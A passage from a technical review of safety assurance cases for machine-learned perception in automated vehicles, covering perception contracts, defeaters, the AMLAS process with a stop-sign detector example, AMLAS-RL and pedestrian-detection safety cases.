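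A tester can check each of these on labelled video, but they also depend on facts unrelated to the camera. On a wet road, where the car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 26.2 metres to stop, and the contract can tolerate only two consecutive misses. The dry road therefore belongs among the assumptions. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann give a similar example, the assumption that the car can still react in time to a person detected 10 metres ahead. With the dry-road figures above, that is true only up to about 33 km/h.

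The limit on consecutive misses also shows why a per-frame false negative rate is not enough. Eighty misses in 1,000 frames are harmless if they occur one at a time, but ten runs of eight could mean ten collisions. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker that remembers earlier detections loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The example uses a safety case template from *The missing link* (2021), which separates the perception task from the component that performs it, so developers can assess two different detectors against the same task definition.

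Control engineers have developed a related but more formal kind of contract. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception contract maps each vehicle state to a set of outputs that the perception system might produce. Engineers can then analyse the control loop using this set in place of the network. But they still have to show that the real outputs stay within the set, and they do this empirically, with recorded inputs and outputs, because the network and its environment are so complex.

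### What could break the contract

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann build the rest of their case on five reasons why a learned detector might be insufficient. For each reason, they include a sub-claim that the developers have dealt with it. They list evidence by type and say that every sub-claim needs more than one type, but for most of the evidence it is obvious which sub-claim it supports.

| Possible cause | Example | Evidence that would help |
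|---|---|---|
| The training data do not reflect the environment | Some critical situations are too rare or too dangerous to film | Amount of data, coverage of known critical scenarios, a systematic search for unknown ones |
| The environment changes | Other drivers adapt to automated cars | Monitoring that compares the objects detected on the road with the expected mix |
| Behaviour is uneven across critical situations | A change too small for people to notice makes the network confidently wrong | Tests for each class of situation, estimates of the model's uncertainty |
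| The training and target platforms differ | The car processes images with a different filter | Heat maps of the pixels that influenced an output, tests in the vehicle |
| The system around the model changes | A new model of car has its camera at a different height | Tests in the vehicle |

The uncertainty estimates distinguish uncertainty due to noise in the observation, which more training data cannot reduce, from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. If the second kind is high for one class of inputs, the training data for that class may be inadequate. Checks in the running car can provide further evidence. For instance, a pedestrian who appears in one frame should also appear in the next, and radar can confirm that something is there.

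The last row has the least evidence. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann warn that changing the lens or camera position can cause insufficiencies that do not show up in development or regression tests and reduce performance only in the field. They do not expect test drives alone to demonstrate the required performance before release, and they conclude that much of the evidence needs verification techniques that do not yet exist.

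### Validation targets for pedestrian detection

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, worked the approach out for pedestrian detection at Bosch, the German car supplier. The hazards are that the car brakes or swerves without need, or that it brakes too late or not at all. For each class of pedestrian they require limits on:

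- the height and width in pixels from which the detector must recognise a person
- how much of the person may be concealed
- false positives and false negatives per 1,000 frames, and misclassifications
- vertical and horizontal deviation from the true position, in pixels.

The detector's confidence value must also reflect how likely a detection is to be correct, because the car keeps a larger safety distance when confidence is low. All the limits are still letters without numerical values, and none restricts consecutive misses.

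They then sort the possible causes of insufficiencies into three gaps. Underspecification means that the intended function is more varied than its specification. To reduce it, developers extend the hazard analysis to conditions such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces, and explicitly exclude unintended uses. The semantic gap, defined more narrowly here than by Burton and Herd, arises when people rely on unwritten knowledge, such as what counts as a pedestrian. The deductive gap comes from invalid assumptions made in turning requirements into an implementation. In machine learning, this can mean that the network has learned the wrong features.

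An omission in the specification can carry through to the data set and the network. For example, if the specification omits firefighters, the data set may contain none, and the network may fail to recognise them. Every later check against the specification could still succeed.

Across the three gaps, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton set 15 validation targets and suggest 34 kinds of evidence. Twelve of the targets use the word "sufficient" or "sufficiently" without saying how much is sufficient. For example, one is that the environment is "sufficiently well known", and another is that overfitting is "sufficiently reduced". They are therefore goals in an argument, not yet the measurable values that ISO 21448 means by validation targets. Developers can use the list to find topics they have forgotten, but not to decide when to stop testing.

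Gauerhof, Munk and Burton do not evaluate the targets, and they note that their diagrams lack a justification for the claim that closing the three gaps is enough. They also report that the industry has not agreed on how much weight each kind of evidence deserves or when a validation activity may end. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) still describes linking a model's metrics to system safety requirements as a key goal for such safety cases.

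Their argument for using a CNN is weaker. They point out that CNNs win image classification contests and assume that this success carries over to driving. In her dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) rejects benchmark rankings as a basis for a safety argument. The best method in a contest may still not be good enough, and one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

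### When a good test result is weak evidence

The safety case depends on the inference that a detector whose test score exceeds a chosen target will also satisfy its contract often enough on all other inputs that meet the assumptions. Burton and colleagues made this inference the subject of confidence arguments.

Burton and colleagues mark six points in a GSN pattern where the case needs such an argument. At two of them, system engineers have to defend the assumptions and show that the guarantees are strong enough for the whole car. The other four points concern the model: its type and training process, the training data, the test data, and the performance results. They look most closely at the last two.

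A developer must argue that the test data represent the input domain and could reveal the faults that matter. These aims can conflict. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton want the validation data to include critical situations even if they are rare on the road. Suppose pedestrians at dusk make up 1% of encounters but half of the test set, and the detector misses 10% of them and 0.1% of all others. Its miss rate is then about 5% on the test set and 0.2% on the road. A developer can convert one rate into the other only if they know how often dusk encounters occur, and that frequency is one of the contract's assumptions.

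The developer must argue that the metric rises and falls with how well the function meets its contract. An average miss rate is a poor measure of this if the danger comes from eight misses in a row. The developer must also show that the result extends to the whole input domain, even where the triggering conditions are unknown. This is the hardest part to support with test data, because an unknown triggering condition may also be missing from the test set.

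Burton and colleagues tried this on occlusion. The usual evidence would be a good score on a test set that includes partly hidden pedestrians. They trained SqueezeNet, a small network, on street scenes from the CityPersons dataset and looked for feature maps (intermediate outputs) that respond to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The ten feature maps they report were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before covering and 5% to 25% after.

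Burton and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to particular body parts, which a count of misses on occluded pedestrians would not reveal. The detector could therefore score well on a test set in which most people are hidden from the left or right, even though such a set would hardly test what happens when a parked car hides their legs. This is a sensible reason to sort the test data by body part, but the experiment does not show that the detector misses people whose legs are hidden. Burton and colleagues chose feature maps that respond to legs, so a weaker response was to be expected when they covered the legs, and they do not report how the detection rate changed. In one of their example images, the detector still finds a woman whose lower half is covered.

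Some tools exhaustively search a region around an image and can prove that no small disturbance within it changes the output. Burton and colleagues note that the proof covers only the selected images, and that its relation to contract performance is unclear. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), say that this kind of robustness provides no evidence that the system as a whole is robust. They recommend defining new properties that matter to a safety case, but suspect that some vision models cannot be verified against any such property.

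### Writing the doubts into the case

TIGARS was a British and Japanese project led by Adelard, a safety consultancy in London. Adelard then wrote a set of argument templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, with an autonomous transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind. In these templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), an alternative to GSN. It permits five kinds of step:

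- split a claim into parts
- replace it with an equivalent claim
- make it more precise
- calculate or prove it
- support it directly with evidence.

A side claim has to explain why each step is valid.

The templates also include defeaters, which are explicit reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without giving a reason to believe it is false. For example, if all the test images come from one summer, a good score is weak evidence that the detector can recognize people in winter coats. Developers extend the case by answering defeaters with new evidence, a changed argument, or an explanation of why they do not apply.

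Defeaters cover much the same ground as the confidence arguments of Burton and colleagues, but with defeaters somebody has to look for reasons not to trust the evidence, which is probably healthier in a company that wants to sell the product. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the right doubts, and Adelard held two workshops with outside experts to collect them.

Bloomfield and colleagues call quantifying the remaining doubt "very much a research topic". In many situations, engineers will instead judge that they have answered a defeater well enough. The argument can also become recursive, because evidence about other evidence needs its own support. Experts had reviewed the templates by 2021, but the next step was still to apply them to a specific vehicle.

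### Replacing integrity levels for machinery

The same question arose for factory robots and driverless transport vehicles in ExamAI, a German project. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how manufacturers of machinery for the European market use functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, whose tables prescribe measures for each safety integrity level (SIL). Adler and Klaes give two reasons why adding tables for machine learning would be hard.

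A measure for a learned model should be as effective as the existing measures at the same SIL. But the standards contain no information on how effective the existing measures for software are, so a committee has nothing to compare the new ones with. Learned models also can't reach the required performance. SIL 4 allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks are wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 classifications, even after developers have applied many good practices. This comparison is a little unfair because one demand on a safety function can involve many images, which gives the system more than one chance to classify correctly.

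Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with an assurance case. Developers first show that they have avoided learned models as far as reasonably practicable, which resembles the gate proposed by Salay and Czarnecki, and that they have limited the consequences of errors in the same way. For each remaining model, they then argue two claims:

- They have reduced the probability of each critical failure as far as reasonably practicable.
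- The probability that remains is below a target.

The first claim rests on how the developers specified, built and analysed the model, and the second mainly on testing. Both also need evidence from operation. It is sensible to make both claims because a team could meet a lenient target with little effort, or work hard and still produce a dangerous model. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) later extended the argument for the target with numerical evidence about test data quality and use outside the intended scope.

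The proposal also uses contracts between companies. A supplier might guarantee that its infrared camera detects workers, on the assumption that their body heat is visible through their clothes. No other component can ensure this, so the assumption becomes a restriction on what workers may wear. After the machine goes into service, measured indicators attached to the claims and assumptions can show whether they still hold.

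### Can anyone audit a free-form argument?

Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal with experts from industry, accident insurance and standardisation. A main objection was that auditors lack objective criteria for accepting an assurance case. With a table of recommended methods, an auditor checks whether the developer applied them, so two auditors will mostly agree and products are easy to compare. But manufacturers who write their own arguments may divide the same claim in completely different ways, and an auditor may accept one argument and reject another for reasons a colleague would not share.

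Adler and Klaes mention a British framework that defines how to assess a safety case but not when to accept it. They also cite a review that found no plausible justification for basing decisions about critical systems on numerical confidence in an argument. Checklists can be faster and cheaper than safety cases. People who know both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare. Suppliers may also want to hide the details of their arguments to protect trade secrets, which makes it harder for others to find mistakes.

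Their best reply is that a table also contains an argument, but an implicit one. An auditor can check every document that a standard requires without seeing why those documents show that the product is safe. This works as long as the committee's assumptions hold, for example that safety functions are fairly simple and do not have to interpret a complex environment, but an auditor cannot tell from the table when those assumptions fail.

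They also suggest that regulators set the first steps of the argument and make the resulting high-level claims compulsory. Their two claims about failure probability might serve as common criteria. They recommend experimental spaces where companies can gain experience with the approach, and financial support for those who help write the standards.

Burton and colleagues instead intend their confidence arguments to help standards committees justify the techniques they recommend. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton also think a convincing safety case needs an industry consensus on methods. This would bring back something like a table of recommended techniques, but with published reasons for each entry.

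The reply about implicit arguments is a good reason not to extend the old tables to machine learning without further thought. It does not resolve the complaint about comparison, because two auditors can read the same explicit argument and still disagree. Compulsory top-level claims would make cases look more alike, but auditors would probably disagree about the evidence instead. One might accept 10,000 test images of half-hidden pedestrians, while another might ask for 100,000.

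## AMLAS: a six-stage process with argument patterns

Auditors find free-form safety cases hard to compare partly because each manufacturer divides the argument in its own way. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to standardise both the development process and the structure of the argument, without going back to tables of techniques for each integrity level. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the six stages of the process. In each stage, developers carry out specified activities, write specified documents and use them to fill the blanks in a GSN argument pattern. The completed patterns make up the safety case for one ML component.

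### From a survey to a process

AMLAS grew out of *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for producing evidence about learned models. The survey divides the life of a model into four stages and lists the properties that the results of each stage should have.

| Stage | Desired properties | One problem they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate | Measuring how completely the data cover the operating conditions |
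| Model learning | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable | Choosing measures that reflect the context of use |
| Model verification | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible | Finding measures of test coverage with a proven benefit |
| Model deployment | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable | Knowing how independent two models can be if they learn from the same data |

"Performant" means the model scores well on suitable measures, and "tolerated" means the rest of the system can handle an occasional wrong output.

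These properties separate problems that would be grouped together under a general requirement for good data. A data set with only German road signs is not relevant to a car in Britain. A set of animal photographs is incomplete if the background always reveals the species. It is unbalanced if one species has far fewer pictures than the others, and inaccurate if some of the labels are wrong. Within completeness, Ashmore and colleagues distinguish conditions in the environment from failures elsewhere in the system. A fly on the camera lens is an environmental condition and a crack in the lens is a failure, so a team that has filmed every kind of weather may still have no images from a damaged camera.

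The survey lists what developers should check but does not define what level would be enough. Ashmore and colleagues consider it impossible to set a threshold for test coverage because nobody has shown what a given level of coverage achieves in practice. They list 35 open problems, with at least six in every stage.

In 2020, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues turned the properties into claims in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The top claim of their pattern is that the model meets its safety requirements in a defined operating context. They ask for confidence arguments at much the same six points as Burton and colleagues did, from the requirements to the verification results. All six arguments use the same template, whose claim is that certain activities ensure that an item, such as the test data, has certain properties.

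In one of their examples, the robustness requirement is that small scratches on the camera lens should not affect accuracy too much. They make this precise by requiring at least 98% accuracy with a scratch of up to one millimetre. The evidence is that developers added artificial scratches to the training images and then tested the model with a lens scratched in the laboratory. Picardi and colleagues dropped reusability, which matters less for safety, and left most of the work on deployment for later.

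AMLAS adds a scoping stage at the beginning, a detailed deployment stage at the end and an argument pattern for each stage. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published a revised version in a journal as *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, which uses a stop-sign detector as its running example. York also offers a prototype tool for Microsoft Visio that builds the safety case as developers enter their documents, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

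| Stage | Main documents | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets the requirements that the system's safety analysis assigns to it |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements for the model, results of checking them | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a log of how the team produced them, results of checking them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
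| 4. Learning | The model, a development log, internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Verification results, a justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a report on the hardware and software platform, an integration test plan and results | The component still meets its safety requirements in the finished system |

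The team works through the stages alongside ordinary development and may return to an earlier stage when it finds a problem. For example, if the model fails verification in fog, the team may need more foggy images or a different requirement.

### Scoping: three limits for a stop-sign detector

Developers begin with descriptions of the system, its environment and the role of the component. They then work out which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component, and state these without mentioning machine learning. They should also consider whether a conventional component or a human supervisor can catch some errors, because the model's requirements can then be less strict.

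In the stop-sign example, a camera sends images to a detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. An object database combines the results from successive frames with data from other sensors, and a decision component controls the brakes. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed.

Paterson and colleagues suggest starting with how many stop signs a careful and competent human driver misses per 1,000 miles. Developers combine this with the number of stop signs on those roads to get a permissible probability of missing any one sign. They then consider how many frames show each sign, how the decision component combines them, and how far away the car must start braking. This leads to three requirements:

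- The detector shall correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none shall be below 1% in each frame.
- It shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The reasoning is sensible, but Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the steps that lead to 95%, 1% or 1.2 metres. The limits also depend heavily on the object database, since a 1% rate at 30 frames a second allows a false stop sign about every three seconds.

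The pattern for this stage contains an explicit assumption that the system's safety analysis has found the right requirements for the component. AMLAS does not examine this assumption. The developers have to support it in the safety case for the whole car, and York has separate guidance for that safety case.

### Requirements: does one score secure all three limits?

The second stage translates the component's requirements into measures that developers can apply to a model. The new requirements must include at least one for performance and one for robustness, which here means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Experts then review the translation, or engineers simulate a system that meets the new requirements and check whether it behaves safely.

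For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues replace the three limits with a single performance requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence needed for a report usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The mean is taken over object classes, but here there is only one. A report counts as correct if its box and the labelled box have a high enough intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

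Paterson and colleagues describe the score as a weighted assessment of all three requirements. But invented examples show that a detector can reach 0.90 and still violate any of them.

- **Missed signs.** A detector finds 90% of the signs and never reports a false one. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It misses one sign in ten, twice as many as the first requirement allows.
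- **False signs.** A test set has 1,000 frames with one stop sign each. The detector finds 950 of them and reports 50 false signs, each in a different frame, and its precision never drops below 95%. Its average precision is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90. It reports false signs in 5% of frames, five times the limit.
- **Position.** A sign 75 centimetres wide is 9.4 pixels wide at 80 metres if the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the detector's box is one pixel too wide and one too high, the overlap is still 0.82, which most benchmarks would accept. But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign 7.7 metres too close.

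The score also depends on the mix of test images. Suppose the detector with the 5% false-report rate is used on roads where only one frame in 100 shows a stop sign. In 10,000 frames it reports 95 real signs and about 500 false ones, so its precision falls from 95% to about 16%, although the detector has not changed.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justification. For the position limit, they propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that an overlap that violates the precision requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show only that the precision requirement never rejects a detector that places signs accurately. A safety case needs the converse, that any detector that violates the position limit also violates the precision requirement.

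A higher threshold for average precision would help a little. Average precision cannot exceed the detector's highest recall, so a score of 0.95 would guarantee that the detector can find 95% of the labelled signs at some confidence setting, but it would not limit false signs per frame at that setting. Keeping the three limits and measuring each one directly on labelled frames would be simpler.

That would also follow York's earlier advice. Ashmore and colleagues argue that aggregated measures can evaluate models effectively only in the simplest cases. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a system developed to satisfy a single measure may meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways. In their pedestrian example, they set separate limits, requiring the detector to locate a feature to within 5 pixels and to recognise a person's presence with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

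### Data: 1,728 combinations of conditions

The robustness requirement is that the detector keeps its mean average precision of 0.90 across the conditions in a table of operating features.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign that is hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
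| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

In the third stage, developers write requirements for the data, generate three data sets and check them against the requirements. Paterson and colleagues use the four properties from the survey, and for completeness they require samples of "each viable combination". The table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so with 100 images for each, the team would need 172,800 images of stop signs alone.

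Counting only "viable" combinations may reduce this number, but somebody has to decide which combinations cannot occur and defend the decision. Some that sound unlikely do occur, such as low sun and fog on an autumn morning.

The example does not show that the data meet this requirement. The developers record the rain, fog and other values for each image, find too few images with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. But heavy rain occurs in 432 of the 1,728 combinations. The new images could make up the shortage and still not include a half-hidden sign in heavy rain with glare, and counts for individual features would not reveal that gap.

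In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues were more cautious about a similar table. Their example has 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that completeness is impossible for most practical systems and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the safety case.

A compromise would be to cover every pair of values. The stop-sign table has only 183 such pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. Software testers use combinatorial testing like this when they cannot test every combination, and Ashmore and colleagues mention a version for neural networks. Testing pairs could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, but a team could meet the requirement.

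The other data requirements also leave much to judgement. For relevance, the images must resemble those from the car's camera and contain only signs found on British roads. The developers have images from Germany, taken with a different camera of the same resolution, so they remove the signs that Britain does not use. Even then, most of the remaining signs stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones, because Germans drive on the right.

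For accuracy, each box must contain the whole stop sign even if something hides part of it. The developers train the labellers and check random samples of their work.

For balance, the data must include equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so the developers achieve balance partly by merging them into one class. They also discard surplus speed-limit signs. Equal numbers may not be a good aim for safety, since a missed stop sign is usually more dangerous than a missed deer warning. Salay and Czarnecki wanted more data for high-risk situations instead.

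### Learning: the development log

In the fourth stage, developers choose a type of model, train many candidates and compare them on internal test data. They record each important decision and the reason for it in a development log. The log is the main evidence for claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. Picardi and colleagues introduced the log because developers often adjust models by trial and error and keep no record of what they tried.

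For the stop signs, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from the weights of an autonomous truck's perception system because they expect the truck to have encountered similar scenes. The log records this reasoning, but it also needs to address the risk, described in the survey, that a model can inherit faults from the model whose weights it reuses. A truck's camera probably also sits higher than a car's, so its view of those scenes may differ.

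Several candidates then meet the limits on missed and false signs. The developers plot the two error rates against each other and discard any candidate that another beats on one rate and at least matches on the other. Choosing among the rest requires a judgement about whether a missed sign in one frame is worse than a false one. To make it, Paterson and colleagues stop using the combined score and return to the original safety requirements, which seems right.

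A medical example in the 2021 guidance shows why the type of error matters. A model for retinal disease classifies patients as urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation. On the test cases, it labelled urgent patients as routine 13 times, while one of the human specialists did so 20 times. Overall accuracy would not show this difference, because it counts such a mistake the same as confusing routine with observation.

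### Verification: data the developers have not seen

AMLAS separates verification data from both the development data and the internal test data. Picardi and colleagues have a separate assurance team collect the verification data. This team looks for difficult and rare cases and does not share them with the developers before the final model exists. Hawkins and colleagues let the degree of separation depend on how critical the model is. Using data from different hospitals may be enough, or the work may need a different team or organisation.

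The reason is that developers can usually find a model that handles any particular image. Suppose the verification data include a stop sign half hidden by a branch in fog. If the developers know about this image, they can add it to the training data or keep training until a candidate model gets it right. The model would then pass, but this would be little evidence that it can handle other half-hidden signs in fog. Internal test data lose their value in a similar way, because developers use the results to choose between candidates.

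Going back to earlier stages weakens this protection because the developers learn something about the hidden data each time a model fails verification, even if they only hear that fog was a problem. A team that repeats the cycle several times with the same images gradually learns what is in them, so it would need fresh verification data for a convincing final test.

Paterson and colleagues want verification data to contain more difficult cases than normal driving does, so they do not require the data to be balanced or complete. Such data is good for finding faults, but, as with the pedestrians at dusk, the score on it does not give the error rate on ordinary roads. The 2021 argument pattern conflicts with this exemption because it includes the claim that all three data sets meet the same data requirements.

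For the stop-sign detector, the verification team adds images of conditions at the extremes of the table and of combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If no real images of these conditions exist, the team alters other images. Fog is a particular concern, and the stated aim is for the detector to see stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver.

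Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert, a tool that represents fog as a mathematical change to an image, of strength epsilon (ε). For the images in the verification set, DeepCert can prove that no fog below a certain strength changes the classification. They illustrate the results with a curve of mean average precision, which falls as ε rises and drops below 0.90 when ε passes 0.5. They argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement if fog in normal operation stays below an ε of 0.5.

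To use this result, somebody has to convert an ε of 0.5 into visibility in metres and then find out how often the fog is thicker than that. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a number means little until engineers translate it into conditions people understand. The test also varies only fog, while the requirement covers every combination in the table. The test compares the detector with the 0.90 threshold, so the developers still need to compare it with a human driver, which they could do by showing people the same foggy images.

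### Deployment: a smaller model and a changing world

The deployment stage in the journal version begins with a log of assumptions about the hardware, software, sensors and inputs. Developers check the actual platform against them, test the component as part of the system, and argue that monitoring will deal with assumptions that later fail.

In the example, the car has the computer the developers expected, but it needs a lighter software library than the one they used for training. The library stores the model's weights with less numerical precision, which can make the detector worse. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware to show that the reduced model still meets the three original limits. Developers can easily overlook this step because they may think of the two versions as the same model.

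The 2021 version of this stage included a log of erroneous behaviour, in which developers predicted the model's mistakes and designed a response to each. For example, if another object briefly hides a pedestrian, the system can ignore a few missed detections because the pedestrian is still there. The journal version replaces this log with the log of assumptions. That seems a loss, because a learned model will make mistakes even when every assumption holds.

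The newer version puts more emphasis on monitoring. While the system is running, it should compare the component's performance with its safety requirements and switch to another component or mode if necessary. This is difficult for a stop-sign detector because nobody labels the images as the car drives. The monitor has to use indirect signs of trouble, such as a disagreement with a map. The organisation should also check whether changes in the environment or in working practices have made the requirements unsuitable.

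A system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer provides an example of the second kind of monitoring. Paterson and colleagues report that deployment revealed a hazard the designers had not identified, in which the system correctly classified a case as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. This case would pass a test that only counts correct diagnoses. After this finding, the team revisited the original hazard analysis, which AMLAS takes as its starting point, and careful work on data, training and verification could not have made up for the requirement missing from it.

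### What the applications have tested

AMLAS has also been applied to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge because sepsis and the hospital setting are complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, safety engineers and ML developers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment before they could work out how a recommendation might contribute to it. The requirements they derived included constraints on how the model learns.

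The wildfire system analyses satellite images and sends alerts. Its developers followed all six stages and built the argument around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting one that does not exist. According to an engineer at Craft Prospect, the space company involved, the work used a simulated monitoring mission (Centre for Assuring Autonomy). Another team applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system.

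These projects show that developers in quite different fields can follow the process and produce a safety case. None of them compared AMLAS with another method, so they cannot show that it makes products safer or helps reviewers find more mistakes. York researchers took part in several of the projects. Paterson and colleagues claim only some evidence of applicability, say their evaluation is continuing, and welcome independent studies such as the one on SMIRK.

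They also name three open questions: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify the desired data properties in terms of safety, and how to monitor whether requirements and evidence remain valid over a system's life. All three arise in the stop-sign example. The first is probably the most urgent, because the data and verification stages both depend on having the right metric.

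### Beyond offline supervised learning

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and finish training before the product goes into service. Hawkins and colleagues focused on this type of learning because it was the main use of machine learning in autonomous systems at the time. The journal version explicitly does not focus on generative models such as large language models.

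The restriction matters because AMLAS needs a data set that a team can inspect before training, and a correct answer for each input. Reinforcement learning usually provides neither, since the model typically learns from rewards for the actions it tries, often in a simulator. The AI Clinician uses a form of reinforcement learning, so its developers were already using AMLAS outside the method's main scope.

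*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the process to reinforcement learning and calls it AMLAS-RL. The biggest change is in the data stage. Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets, and the developers do not see the verification plan. The four data properties now apply largely to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the real dynamics accurately and cover the operating environment.

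Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must:

- reach its destination in at least 60% of missions before its energy runs out
- spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones
- hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached destination | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
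| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passes both random tests but fails two of the three requirements when it starts near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage. This illustrates why verifiers should look for difficult cases, although the developers' result was already marginal. Three more failures in 1,000 missions would have taken it below 60%.

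The second requirement has the same weakness as the precision score for stop signs. It limits the time the vehicle may spend in unsafe zones, but the test result is an average over missions. Many missions could exceed 20 time steps even with an average of about 16.

The verifiers also build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and check formal versions of the requirements against it. The published formulas swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula, as written, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that this is only a slip in the text. It still shows why AMLAS is right to call for a written justification of the translation, since a proof about the wrong formula would look just as rigorous.

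Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, produce driving actions from camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, argue that existing methods do not address hazards from the user's instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when someone is behind it. They list AMLAS and AMLAS-r among recent approaches to assuring ML systems.

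Their own approach, RAISE, has one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. To fill in the patterns, developers extend the usual hazard analysis with a list of safe events, which describe what should happen when the car follows a suitable instruction. Yu and colleagues apply RAISE to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, in nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing.

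RAISE works mainly at the level of the whole driving system, so developers would still need something like AMLAS to argue about the model's data and training. But language makes the completeness problem harder. The stop-sign table has only six features with a few values each, yet it produces 1,728 combinations. A passenger can phrase a request to reverse in any number of ways, and a list of nine driving situations does not limit what they might say.

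## Two worked safety cases for pedestrian detection

The stop-sign example shows how the AMLAS documents fit together but contains hardly any test results. Two pedestrian-detection projects report many more. Bosch and the University of York made a partial safety case using recorded street video, and a Swedish consortium made a complete one using a simulator.

### A car approaching a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that the car as a whole shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. It leaves aside the requirement that the car should not stop unnecessarily. The car drives itself on British roads, in daylight and in varying weather, and the paper assumes that pedestrians cross the road only at crossings. The car's camera takes 30 images a second.

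They derive these requirements for the detector:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It shall not miss any of them in more than one frame in five.
- It shall place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It shall perform as required in every situation within the ODD, and also when defined faults occur, such as a scratched lens.

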